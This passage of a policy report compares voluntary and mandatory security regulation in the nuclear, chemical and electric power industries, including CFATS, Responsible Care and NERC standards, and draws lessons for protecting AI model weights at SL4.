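The same condition determines whether a firm keeps a measure, except that money already spent no longer counts. Suppose that, in the invented case, 300 of the 400 goes on construction and 100 on running the system. Once the system is built, the firm will keep it even if the threat of a mandate disappears, because running it costs 100 and saves 150. If construction instead costs 100 and operation 300, the firm will drop the system when the threat disappears. Many of the burdens at SL4, such as device restrictions and slower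 access to the weights, are ongoing, so a developer could save money or time by abandoning the measures at any point.

The cost of keeping a commitment can rise without a matching rise in a firm's reasons to keep it. A firm that moves up a security level protects the public much more than before, but may not reduce its own losses by much. Mandates have a similar problem. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Viscusi and Zeckhauser's argument that the cost of compliance climbs steeply as a standard gets stricter, while the expected penalty for ignoring it stays about the same. Past some point, a stricter standard can lower overall performance because more firms decide to risk being caught. A government that wants SL4 therefore has to raise the expected cost of refusing along with its demands, whether or not the program is voluntary.

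### Polluters that promised to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when firms keep voluntary commitments. They followed a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had formally committed to regulate themselves. They examined which commitments led to better compliance practices and results, and how that depended on regulators' actions at the time.

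Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep voluntary commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep theirs. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement.

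The results fit responsive regulation fairly well. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that punishment works best in the background, where it keeps managers from considering cheating without making them feel like suspects. Regular inspection keeps punishment in the background, while an explicit threat brings it to the foreground. The importance of inspecting competitors also fits the adoption condition, since a firm loses less by complying when its rivals must comply too.

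But the study was observational. Facilities that volunteered without a threat may have been better managed or more willing to comply, and the statistics may not fully separate this from the effect of the threat. The facilities also volunteered to police their own compliance with a binding statute. AI developers mostly promise things that no law requires and face no routine inspection, so the conditions in which the polluters kept their word are largely missing.

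### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power is the most encouraging case for self-regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a 1989 estimate that US regulators monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year.

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities visits each plant, watches people work and rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them among its members' chief executives, so a company that does badly has to face its peers.

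Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) pay dues and in return get expert criticism and lessons from accidents elsewhere. Membership also gives them access to insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires it and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. A utility can legally leave INPO, but it would lose that coverage and could expect hard questions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down.

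Peer pressure had little effect at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, until the regulator stepped in. INPO warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management for years. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the company's leadership, and its chairman and president both left in 1988. INPO's criticism led to change only once the shutdown was costing the company money every day.

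Training moved from a voluntary arrangement to co-regulation. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for plant staff. The commission instead issued a policy statement in 1985 that relied on an INPO-managed program for accrediting plants' training. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough because Congress had demanded binding requirements. The NRC issued a rule in 1993, and the industry kept its accreditation program as a way to comply.

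Over the same period, US reactors went from producing less than 60 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 to about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and stronger companies bought weaker plants. The system also had failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid, damage that INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors had both missed.

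The nuclear power industry had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Another meltdown anywhere in the country might have closed every plant, and federal law requires each reactor owner to help pay for a major accident at another owner's plant, up to a maximum that now exceeds $150 million per reactor. In the adoption condition, a utility's private loss therefore included much of the harm from other utilities' mistakes. An accident would also be public, whereas a theft of model weights could stay secret for years and would not obviously damage the victim's rivals or turn the public against them.

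INPO's method of peer review could still be useful to AI developers. Engineers from one company know what to look for at another, and findings about security weaknesses could be kept confidential, as plant ratings are. But AI developers guard their methods from each other far more closely than regulated utilities do, and no insurer or licensing body yet fills the role that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and the NRC fill for nuclear plants.

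### Capture, bluff and paper compliance

Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions that encourage cooperation between officials and firms also encourage corruption and capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. They propose giving citizens' groups a role in regulation, as a third party that can watch both sides and report problems. Such oversight is difficult in security because a developer cannot show outsiders the details of its defenses without helping attackers. A government may also be reluctant to punish a company whose products it needs, as the Booz Allen case suggested.

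Another objection concerns enforcement pyramids whose harshest sanctions are never used. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a survey of 96 Australian regulatory agencies that identified a group with enormous powers, such as taking over banks or closing television stations, that hardly ever used them. They call these agencies benign big guns. The pattern is equally consistent with threats that work so well that nobody has to carry them out and with agencies too timid to act. The survey could not measure which agencies achieved their goals.

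Some regulators rely on bluff. The book discusses a study of British water pollution inspectors who acted as if prosecution would be terrible and inevitable, although the fines were trivial. One company willing to go to court could have exposed the bluff. An agency can also reveal its own weakness, as the chairman of Australia's broadcasting regulator did in 1987 by publicly calling it a toothless tiger. AI developers have lawyers and lobbyists who can tell whether a threatened mandate has the votes to pass, so a bluff would probably not last long.

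A regulator must detect an offense before it can punish it. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) discusses a government department that deployed its inspectors too inflexibly, and asks what the enforcement pyramid and similar theories can offer regulators with such problems. Model theft would be especially hard to detect. Tit for tat also assumes that the regulator and firm meet repeatedly and that the regulator can tolerate being cheated once, but a later penalty cannot recover model weights that a state has already copied.

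Braithwaite's web page *responsive regulation* lists later studies that he considers evidence that the theory works, including a 2016 systematic review of ways to deter corporate crime. He is hardly a neutral judge, though, and reviews of corporate crime don't cover firms that merely decline to make voluntary commitments.

Firms can also comply only on paper, writing policies and appointing officers while the work goes on as before. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a company's own inspectors were often better than the government's. At one Australian drug plant, the parent company sent three inspectors unannounced twice a year, for more than a week each time, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year. But executives can overrule their own inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite predicted that a purely voluntary program would stop violations that cost the company money,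 some that cost nothing to fix, and a few whose correction pays off later, and that managers would commonly ignore recommendations beyond that.

The paper proposes requiring a firm's compliance director to tell the regulator whenever management overrules the compliance staff, and making the director criminally liable for failing to do so. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a head of security who had to report to the government each time executives chose speed over protecting the model weights. A company that only publishes a security pledge takes on no such duty.

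## Chemical plants: from voluntary to mandatory and back

The United States has tried both voluntary and mandatory security at its chemical plants. Until 2007, most owners decided how much security they needed. The government then began to impose standards on the most dangerous sites, but its authority to do so lapsed in July 2023 and the decision returned to the owners. The industry also has a longer record of regulating itself on safety and pollution, which shows how much a trade association can get from its members when it has little power to punish them.

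### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls also found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even careful companies suffered when a careless one had an accident. In 1988 the industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, started a program called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

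King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how the program worked in the 1990s. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities rather than results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could do so by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm graded its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the report, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

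Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Some thought peer pressure would be enough, since the association held thousands of meetings a year at which lagging firms had to face better ones. Others expected companies to join for the reputation without doing the work. King and Lenox added that membership could act as a smoke screen, because outsiders who cannot see how a plant is run cannot tell a poor performer that joins from a good one.

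King and Lenox tested these predictions on about 1,500 chemical companies. They used data on toxic emissions that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1987 and 1996, and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products. Members cut their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

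The comparison cannot show what members would have done without the program. They might have improved slowly because they had already made the cheapest pollution cuts, although King and Lenox also found that members tended to be dirtier before they joined, which should have left them more to cut.

Results for accidents are more favorable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the cost of accidents to the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. In the published version, covering plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds. The two results are compatible because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Self-interest therefore did more to support a voluntary code in preventing explosions.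 Theft of model weights probably falls in between, since the developer bears part of the loss.

In 2005 the association began to require certification by outside auditors. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members with nonmembers before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Severe accidents are rare, so a modest benefit might not show up, but the result is a reason not to assume that auditing a program improves its results.

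Membership did bring firms one benefit from the government. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned environmental inspections than nonmembers, and possibly more lenient ones. Inspectors seem to have trusted firms because they were members. This reward is questionable because Short and Toffel found that firms keep voluntary promises better when regulators watch them closely.

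### A security code after September 2001

The association was already working on security guidance before the September 11, 2001, attacks and published detailed recommendations within weeks of them, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. In June 2002 it added a security code to Responsible Care. Each member had to rank its plants by risk, look for weak points using an approved method, write a plan to fix them and carry it out. An independent party then had to confirm that the plant had made the physical improvements in its plan. The lowest-risk plants could use a simpler method and skip this check.

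The independent party could be an insurer, the local police or the fire service. It confirmed that promised measures, such as a fence, were in place, but did not judge whether the company had assessed its risks competently or whether the measures were enough. In *Homeland Security*, GAO director Stephenson (2004) told Congress that the system did not provide a high level of assurance. The association later also required periodic outside audits of members' security programs.

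Participation within the association was high. All 120 plants in the highest risk group had completed their assessments by early 2004, as had the 372 in the next group. By October 2005, 95 percent of member companies had affirmed that they had systems in place for physical security, computer security and distribution. The association put its members' security spending since the attacks at $2 billion, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2006). That is about $1 million for each of roughly 2,000 plants, paid by the firms themselves. The program was more than paperwork, although some of the spending would probably have happened anyway after September 11.

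The program's members owned or operated only about 1,000 of the roughly 15,000 facilities that held enough of a dangerous chemical to fall under the EPA's rules on accidental releases. The rest included farm suppliers, refineries, food warehouses and water treatment works. Members probably accounted for a larger share of the danger than of the sites, since in the 1990s they produced most of the industry's output by volume.

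Other trade associations differed in how they checked compliance. The chemical distributors' association sent an auditor to each member every three years and expelled 20 companies that failed to comply, so an association can punish members if it is willing to lose them. The specialty chemical makers adopted the Responsible Care security code in 2002 but replaced it in October 2005 with their own program, which required outside verification only at plants covered by the EPA's accident rules. The paint makers' code had no outside verification.

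### What officials could not find out

The EPA calculated that a worst-case release at any of 123 plants could put more than a million people at risk. The estimate overstates the likely harm because it includes everyone in a circle around the plant, whereas a gas cloud would drift in one direction. The government still had reason to want to know how well owners guarded these sites.

The federal government had few ways to check security at chemical plants. The Justice Department visited 11 plants and never finished the national study that Congress had ordered. EPA staff paid informal visits to about 30. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which took over the job in 2003, identified 3,400 high-priority facilities and had assessed 38 of them, or about 1 percent, by the end of 2005. DHS could not enter most plants without the owner's permission, order an owner to look for weaknesses or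 require the owner to fix them. It also did not know how many companies took part in the industry's programs.

Other evidence was limited but not reassuring. Every year from 2001 to 2005, reporters and environmental activists got into plants, including some belonging to members of the American Chemistry Council, and reached chemical tanks or control centers. In a 2004 union survey covering 189 plants, only 44 percent of respondents thought their company's precautions were effective. Neither source shows what was typical, because journalists look for the worst plants and a union may be in dispute with management.

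Because DHS depended on owners' goodwill, it also kept the EPA off its site visits. Owners would have objected to visits from an agency that regulated them. DHS thought it lost little by excluding the EPA, which it considered a safety agency with no expertise in security. EPA officials disagreed, pointing out that their inspectors already knew plants across the country.

GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003) recommended that the administration propose a law requiring plants to assess and correct their vulnerabilities. GAO recommended this more because nobody in government could tell whether the voluntary programs were working well than because it had proof of bad security. GAO repeated the advice in 2006, and by then DHS agreed that it needed the authority.

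Many industry representatives also wanted a law, although they disagreed about its contents. Some complained that small firms could not afford improvements and asked for grants or tax breaks. Others wanted the government to specify how much security was enough. Members of Congress had introduced bills to regulate the plants in every Congress since 2001, so the security code developed under a credible threat of legislation, but it did not prevent a law from passing.

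### The mandatory program

In the fall of 2006 Congress gave DHS power over high-risk chemical plants, and in April 2007 the department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). CISA, the DHS agency created in 2018, later ran the program.

The program first required facilities to report their holdings if they had more than a set amount of any of some 300 listed chemicals. The government then decided whether each site was high-risk, based on what a terrorist could do by releasing, stealing or sabotaging the chemicals. Over the years it screened more than 40,000 facilities. In 2023 about 3,200 counted as high-risk, out of an estimated 45,000 facilities nationwide that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals.

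A high-risk site submitted an assessment of its vulnerabilities, and DHS placed it in one of four tiers, with higher tiers requiring more protection. The owner then wrote a site security plan covering 18 performance standards on matters such as fencing, access, computer security and background checks. The standards set outcomes and left the method to the owner, and the law barred DHS from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure. This gave plants much of the flexibility they had under Responsible Care, but a government official now judged whether the result was good enough.

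Inspectors were supposed to visit about every two years. If a plant fell short, the government could order it to correct the problem, fine it (up to $25,000 a day under the original rule) and ultimately order it to stop operating. Owners paid for security at their plants, and taxpayers paid for the inspectors. Port facilities, public water systems, wastewater plants and sites run by the Defense and Energy departments were exempt, so the mandate did not cover some large stores of dangerous chemicals.

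For years the program barely worked. A congressman said at a hearing that DHS had not approved any of more than 4,000 security plans by the end of 2011 (The Washington Times, 2012). In 2013 GAO estimated that clearing the backlog could take another seven to nine years. DHS simplified its reviews and had largely cleared the backlog by 2017. As with the Pentagon's certification program, the government had required proof of security before it had the capacity to review it.

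By 2023 CISA was carrying out about 160 inspections a month, according to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023), a post by the CISA official in charge of chemical security. That is enough to reach 3,200 sites in under two years. More than a third of the inspections found gaps, such as unmonitored alarm systems and missing background checks, which the plants then had to fix. Many of these sites had been under the rules for a decade or more. This suggests that a mandate without inspections would have achieved much less.

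CISA also claimed large improvements overall. An article in HSToday, a homeland security news site, put the average security gain at high-risk plants at nearly 60 percent over 15 years. The agency was campaigning to save the program when these claims appeared, and a percentage gain in security depends heavily on the scoring method.

### One objection in the Senate

Congress had never made the program permanent, and its authority was due to expire on July 28, 2023. The responsible House committee voted unanimously to renew it, according to Representative Laurel Lee, who led the bill (Congressional Record, 2023). The full House then passed the two-year extension by 409 votes to 1. With the summer recess approaching, the Senate could pass it quickly only if no senator objected. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and the authority expired.

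Paul complained that the program duplicated other agencies' work and favored big companies, which could afford compliance officers, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. He offered to let the bill through if the Senate attached his proposal against duplicate federal programs. He also thought the mandate unnecessary, arguing that "Every company has a self-incentive to protect hazardous chemicals," as Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) reported. In a speech quoted in ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024), he said companies had managed through insurance before the government got involved.

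Paul is right that companies have such an incentive, and the $2 billion that association members reported spending before 2007 supports this. His point about small firms also has some merit, since many of the same difficulties appeared in defense contracting. But insurance on a plant mainly protects the owner's property. An owner who is fully insured against losing a chlorine tank still has too little reason to consider the risk to the neighborhood downwind. DHS estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility using high-risk chemicals.

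Few people expected the lapse to last. Axios thought Congress would probably renew the program in September. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, who had asked GAO to study the effects of ending the program, remarked, "I guess we'll find out this way." Paul predicted that nobody would notice the lapse.

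The regulated companies wanted the rules back, and chemical trade associations campaigned for renewal, as 3E's *Amid security concerns chemical industry and government unite for CFATS reinstatement* described. One reason was that companies could not vet staff without the government. Another, according to Murray, was that stable rules let plants plan their security budgets years ahead. Firms that had already paid for fences and guards probably also wanted their competitors to bear the same expense. Firms can therefore support a mandate once they have complied with it, even if they would have resisted it at first.

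Supporters have not been able to renew the program. In June 2024 Lee tried to attach a two-year extension to the annual defense bill, but the House Rules Committee kept it from a vote, HSToday reported. The program was still lapsed in 2026, three years after it expired, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. Paul has chaired the Senate committee that handles the program since January 2025.

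### ChemLock, the voluntary successor

CISA started a voluntary program called ChemLock in 2021 and expanded it after the lapse. Any facility with dangerous chemicals can ask for free help, including a visit from a specialist, staff training, written guidance and exercises that simulate an attack. A facility does not have to follow the advice, and CISA cannot penalize it for stopping. Murray wrote in November 2023 that ChemLock was "in no way a replacement" for the mandatory program.

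| | Mandatory program, mid-2023 | Voluntary arrangements, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that had to meet federal standards | About 3,200 | None under this program |
| Reporting of chemical stocks to CISA | Required above set amounts | Not required |
| Visits | About 160 inspections a month | On request, with most on-site assessments discontinued |
| New names checked against the terrorist watchlist | About 9,000 a month | None |
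| If a plant falls short | Orders, fines, possible closure | Nothing |

CISA has therefore lost both its power to punish and its accurate information about where dangerous chemicals are. Murray estimated that in the first four months after the mandatory program lapsed, at least 200 facilities had acquired chemicals that should have brought them under closer protection. ChemLock can reach only facilities that ask for help, and the owners who most need an inspection may be the least likely to request one.

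Neither Murray nor GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, gives a count of ChemLock visits, so the fall from 160 inspections a month is hard to measure exactly. It must have been steep, because CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 at the end of September 2024 to 52 a year later, after the administration cut the agency's workforce. CISA told GAO that it had greatly reduced most of ChemLock's services. It still offers training and online guidance.

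These cuts make it harder to compare the voluntary program with the mandatory one. In September 2024, more than a year after the mandate lapsed, the agency still had nearly all its authorized staff. ChemLock shrank because the government stopped paying for it, not because plants lost interest. Cuts on that scale would have hurt a mandatory program too, but plants would still have been required to submit security plans and reports and make repairs while inspectors were scarce. ChemLock has no such requirements.

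The companies GAO interviewed said they had lost trust in CISA because the people they knew had left. Those officials had understood individual plants, and companies could discuss weaknesses with them candidly without fearing punishment. One company recalled that its contact had coordinated police, firefighters, social services and a neighboring railroad after a campfire spread to its fence. Some of this familiarity came from the old program, whose inspectors later supported plants as advisers. A government can easily dismantle a voluntary service built on such relationships, but rebuilding it would take years.

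### The check that companies cannot do

Companies and officials agreed that staff vetting was the worst loss. High-risk plants had to check employees and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search directly. CISA opened a vetting service to the riskiest plants in December 2015, more than eight years after the rules took effect, and extended it to all covered plants in 2019. A plant could send names to CISA or rely on other federal checks, such as the identity card for port workers.

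The service vetted approximately 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist. It cost the government about $500,000 a year, or around $8 per person over its life. The check was cheap, and a single insider could do great harm with a plant's chemicals, although only about one person in 38,000 matched and a match does not prove a plot. If hiring continued at the old pace, about 330,000 people had started work without the check by September 2026. At the earlier match rate, eight or nine of them would have been on the watchlist.

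GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to vet staff voluntarily, and that it ask Congress for authority if necessary. DHS refused, citing privacy, legal and cost concerns. Without a regulation, DHS would have to settle how to protect people's personal data and how someone wrongly flagged could appeal. CISA officials also worried that they could not predict how many plants would join. GAO replied that CISA could limit participation, and kept its recommendation open.

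The refusal matters to AI developers because they face a similar problem. Experts worry that some insiders at AI companies may be working for a foreign state, and private employers cannot search intelligence files to check. Access to government vetting could be one of the most attractive benefits of a voluntary partnership. But the experience of chemical plants shows that companies may badly want vetting and still not get it, because a government can find it legally easier to vet people under a mandate than at a company's request.

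### Three years without measurements

Nobody has systematically measured security at the plants since 2023. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects of ending the program. GAO tried to examine the old inspection data, but CISA no longer kept them in a usable form, and GAO judged them unreliable. CISA's last documented assessment of risks to the whole chemical sector dates from 2015. It finished drafting a new one in February 2025, but the administration has put the draft on hold while it reviews its infrastructure policy.

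GAO's evidence about conditions at the plants comes mainly from CISA officials, an industry council, three trade associations and six companies. It chose some of the companies because they belonged to that council or CISA officials recommended them, and only those willing to meet took part. Firms like these are probably more careful than average, and GAO warns that their views do not represent the industry. Their complaints are good evidence that a service has disappeared, but they do little to show that plants have become less safe. An absence of attacks would not show whether safety has changed either, because terrorist attacks on American chemical plants were rare before 2007, when no such rules existed.

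Firms are more likely to cut guards, alarm monitoring, background checks and repeated training, which are ongoing expenses, than fences and cameras they have already paid for. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* reports that its members still face outside audits under Responsible Care, so they may have kept more of these protections than other companies. Researchers could test both predictions by revisiting a sample of the 3,200 plants and comparing current security with the old security plans. They would need the owners' permission to enter, as DHS did in 2005.

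## Electric power and pipelines: voluntary rules until a major failure

The chemical rules lapsed in 2023, and no disaster has led to their return. Electric power and pipelines moved from voluntary to binding rules after major failures. American power companies followed voluntary reliability rules for almost four decades, until a blackout in 2003 led Congress to make the rules binding. Pipeline operators had voluntary federal security guidelines until a ransomware attack in 2021 shut the country's largest fuel pipeline. The grid now has permanent rules that the industry drafts, while pipelines still operate under emergency orders that the government renews every year.

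### Voluntary rules among neighbors

In November 1965 a relay near Niagara Falls tripped a power line, and the failure spread until about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario had no electricity. Legislators proposed an Electric Power Reliability Act in 1967, according to Industrial Defender's *What Is NERC CIP*, but the bill did not pass. In June 1968 the utilities founded their own voluntary organization, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

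NERC's rules were mostly engineering criteria. Under the most important one, each utility was supposed to run its part of the network so that the sudden loss of any single line or power plant would not bring down the rest. Utilities had good reasons to comply. Their networks were connected, so one company's mistake could black out its neighbors, and their engineers met regularly. Most utilities were also monopolies, and their customers paid for whatever spending regulators approved.

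In the 1990s federal policy opened the wholesale power market to competition, and neighboring power companies became rivals. Although the rules had changed little, following them had become more expensive, because a company that held back some of its capacity for everyone's safety could now lose sales to one that did not. NERC's leaders concluded that voluntary compliance would not last and asked Congress to make the rules binding. The Senate passed a bill in 2000, but the House did not.

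In a document written days before the 2003 blackout, NERC was still warning of "a marked increase in the number and seriousness of violations" and complaining that it had no effective way to correct them, according to The Electricity Forum's *North American Electric Reliability Council Warned of Potential Blackout*.

### What the blackout inquiry found

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the operators did not notice. Over the next hour and a half, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall, and each line shut off. Shortly after 4 p.m. the failure spread beyond Ohio, and within minutes about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

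The Washington Times (2004) reported that a joint US-Canadian task force had found at least seven violations of NERC's rules. FirstEnergy had not returned its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, had not warned its neighbors and had not trained its operators adequately. The regional grid coordinator had also failed to alert others. The voluntary standards already included many of the safeguards that would have helped, but the companies had ignored them. Investigators thought that cutting 200 megawatts of demand, a small fraction of the region's use, an hour earlier might have contained the problem.

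NERC could not fine anyone for breaking its reliability rules. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) therefore made mandatory compliance, with substantial penalties, its top recommendation. The task force wanted a single body to develop and enforce the rules, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004). It also wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the companies it oversaw, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004).

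### How the industry writes binding rules

The Energy Policy Act of August 8, 2005, enacted about sixteen months after the task force reported, made the reliability standards mandatory under the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which already regulated interstate power sales. Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* explains that the act let FERC appoint an outside organization to develop the standards, and FERC chose NERC. The first standards became enforceable on June 18, 2007, according to NERC's *Milestones*.

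The result is co-regulation, in which a team drawn largely from the industry drafts each standard, and utilities, large customers and other groups vote on it. NERC weights the votes so that no one group can dominate, and a draft needs a two-thirds majority. FERC can approve the standard or send it back. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a subject the industry has neglected, but it cannot write one itself. Six regional bodies audit the companies and propose penalties, which NERC reviews and files with FERC.

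FERC has used its powers. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physically protecting the most important substations. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. FERC also reviews NERC's decisions about who must comply. In February 2008 it sent back a decision that had placed a federal power agency under the rules, according to FERC's *Electric Reliability*.

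The law originally allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. FERC adjusts the limit for inflation, and in January 2025 raised it to about $1.58 million. Actual fines are usually far smaller. In January 2019, NERC announced one of the largest for security, a $10 million settlement over 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards, 13 of which it considered serious. NERC withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy. Duke's 2018 revenue was about $24.5 billion, so the fine equaled less than four hours of sales and would have given a utility that worried only about fines little reason to change.

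Public embarrassment adds little pressure to comply, because since 2020 NERC has filed its cybersecurity cases confidentially to keep attackers from using the information in them. Regulators of AI security would also have to choose between publicly naming a careless developer and keeping its weaknesses secret.

### Utilities that found nothing critical

NERC began its work on cybersecurity with a voluntary standard, Urgent Action 1200. It was adopted in the same month as the blackout, covered the security of control centers, and asked companies to certify their own compliance. According to FERC, it remained voluntary until June 2006, and NERC submitted eight successor standards for approval that August. FERC approved them in January 2008 but demanded changes, including the removal of language that let companies apply "reasonable business judgment" in carrying out the rules.

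The most important weakness was in the first of the eight standards. It required each company to devise its own method of assessing risk and use it to list its critical assets, meaning equipment whose loss would affect the reliability of the grid. The company then listed the computer systems essential to those assets. The other seven standards protected only the systems on this second list, so a company that listed no systems had almost nothing further to do.

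*Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer, gave the results of a survey covering the second half of 2008. Only 31 percent of the companies that responded reported at least one critical asset, and 23 percent reported a critical computer system. Among companies that owned or ran power plants, 29 percent had identified a critical asset. Fewer than 63 percent of transmission line owners had done so, although the grid depends on these lines. In *Assante Throws Down the Gauntlet on CIP 002* (2009), a security specialist writing on Dale Peterson's blog doubted that anyone could justify numbers that low.

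Some of the low figures were legitimate. Assante pointed out that most of the smaller companies on NERC's register owned nothing important enough to need the strictest protection. Others may have been honest mistakes. Engineers had for decades designed the grid to survive the loss of any one component, so they could conclude that it would cope without a given substation and leave that substation off the list. But an attacker could disable many substations at once, or take control of equipment and misuse it. Assante therefore asked companies to assume that every asset was critical and then rule out those that were not, instead of starting with an empty list.

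Companies also had a financial reason to list too few assets, since each one listed cost them money. The rules generally counted a computer system as critical only if it used certain kinds of network connection or could be reached by a dial-up modem, so a company could sometimes avoid them by keeping older equipment. A survey cannot show whether a company left assets out by honest error or to evade the rules. Either way, important equipment had no binding protection three years after Congress had made reliability rules mandatory.

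Closing the gap took years. NERC (2011) defended a proposal to replace the companies' own judgment with "bright-line" criteria, which are fixed tests based on measures such as a power plant's output or a line's voltage. A later version, which sorts systems into high, medium and low impact, took effect in July 2016, more than eight years after FERC approved the first standards. Because one test applied stricter rules to computer systems that could affect 1,500 megawatts or more of generation, some owners of large plants divided their control networks until no single system reached that level. This reduced their obligations, but it also improved security somewhat, because an intruder who broke into one part could do less damage.

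Companies can therefore game mandates, most easily through the definition of what they cover. A law that let each AI developer decide which of its models were sensitive enough to protect would invite the same response, because the developer knows its models best and has the most to gain from a short list. The advantage of a mandate was that it let officials discover the problem and eventually correct it. Companies had to answer the survey and undergo audits, which began in July 2009, whereas under a purely voluntary program nobody would have had to explain an empty list.

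### Customers who pay the bill

The cost of security is easier to bear for a regulated utility than for almost any other company. A state commission or FERC sets the rates it can charge, using roughly this formula:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × value of past investment)

Suppose a utility with a million customers buys a $20 million security system that will last ten years, and its regulator allows an 8 percent return. Ignoring taxes, the utility can collect $2 million for depreciation and $1.6 million as a return in the first year, or $3.60 per customer. In this invented example, a large expense for the company becomes a small one for each customer. Most customers cannot easily leave, because no other company can deliver their power.

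The regulator must agree that the spending was prudent. For interstate transmission, the 2005 act made this easier by directing FERC to let companies recover the prudent costs of complying with the mandatory standards. A utility that wants to go beyond the standards is less certain to recover its costs, since a commission could call the extra spending unnecessary. Congress addressed this in 2021 by telling FERC to create incentives for voluntary cybersecurity spending. Under the rule FERC adopted in 2023, a utility can treat some of these expenses as an investment and earn a return on them for up to five years. FERC dropped an earlier proposal to offer an extra profit margin. Customers, rather than taxpayers, fund the incentive.

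A utility earns a return on equipment but usually only gets its money back on salaries, so it has some reason to buy hardware even when hiring analysts would be better. Independent producers, which generate about two fifths of American electricity, mostly fall outside this system because they sell at market prices and have no guarantee of recovering what they spend. That may be part of the reason power plant owners declared critical assets so much less often than transmission owners, though another may be that many of them run small plants.

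An AI developer resembles the independent producer. No regulator sets its prices or guarantees that it will recover its costs, and a customer who dislikes a price increase can switch to a competitor, sometimes to a model that is free to download. It can recover some costs on defense contracts, but those are a small part of its business. If a rule bound every leading American developer, each could raise prices with less fear of losing customers to the others, though foreign competitors would still gain an advantage. Without such a rule, a company that pays for SL4 protection has to take the money out of its profits or research budget.

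### Pipelines before Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has been responsible for pipeline security since its creation in 2001, but for almost twenty years it chose not to regulate. It published security guidelines in 2011, revised them in 2018, and offered to visit companies and review their plans. Operators received free advice, paid for their own improvements, and could decline a review without penalty. TSA did not track whether companies adopted its cybersecurity guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), and critics complained that the voluntary approach was unenforceable and that companies applied it unevenly.

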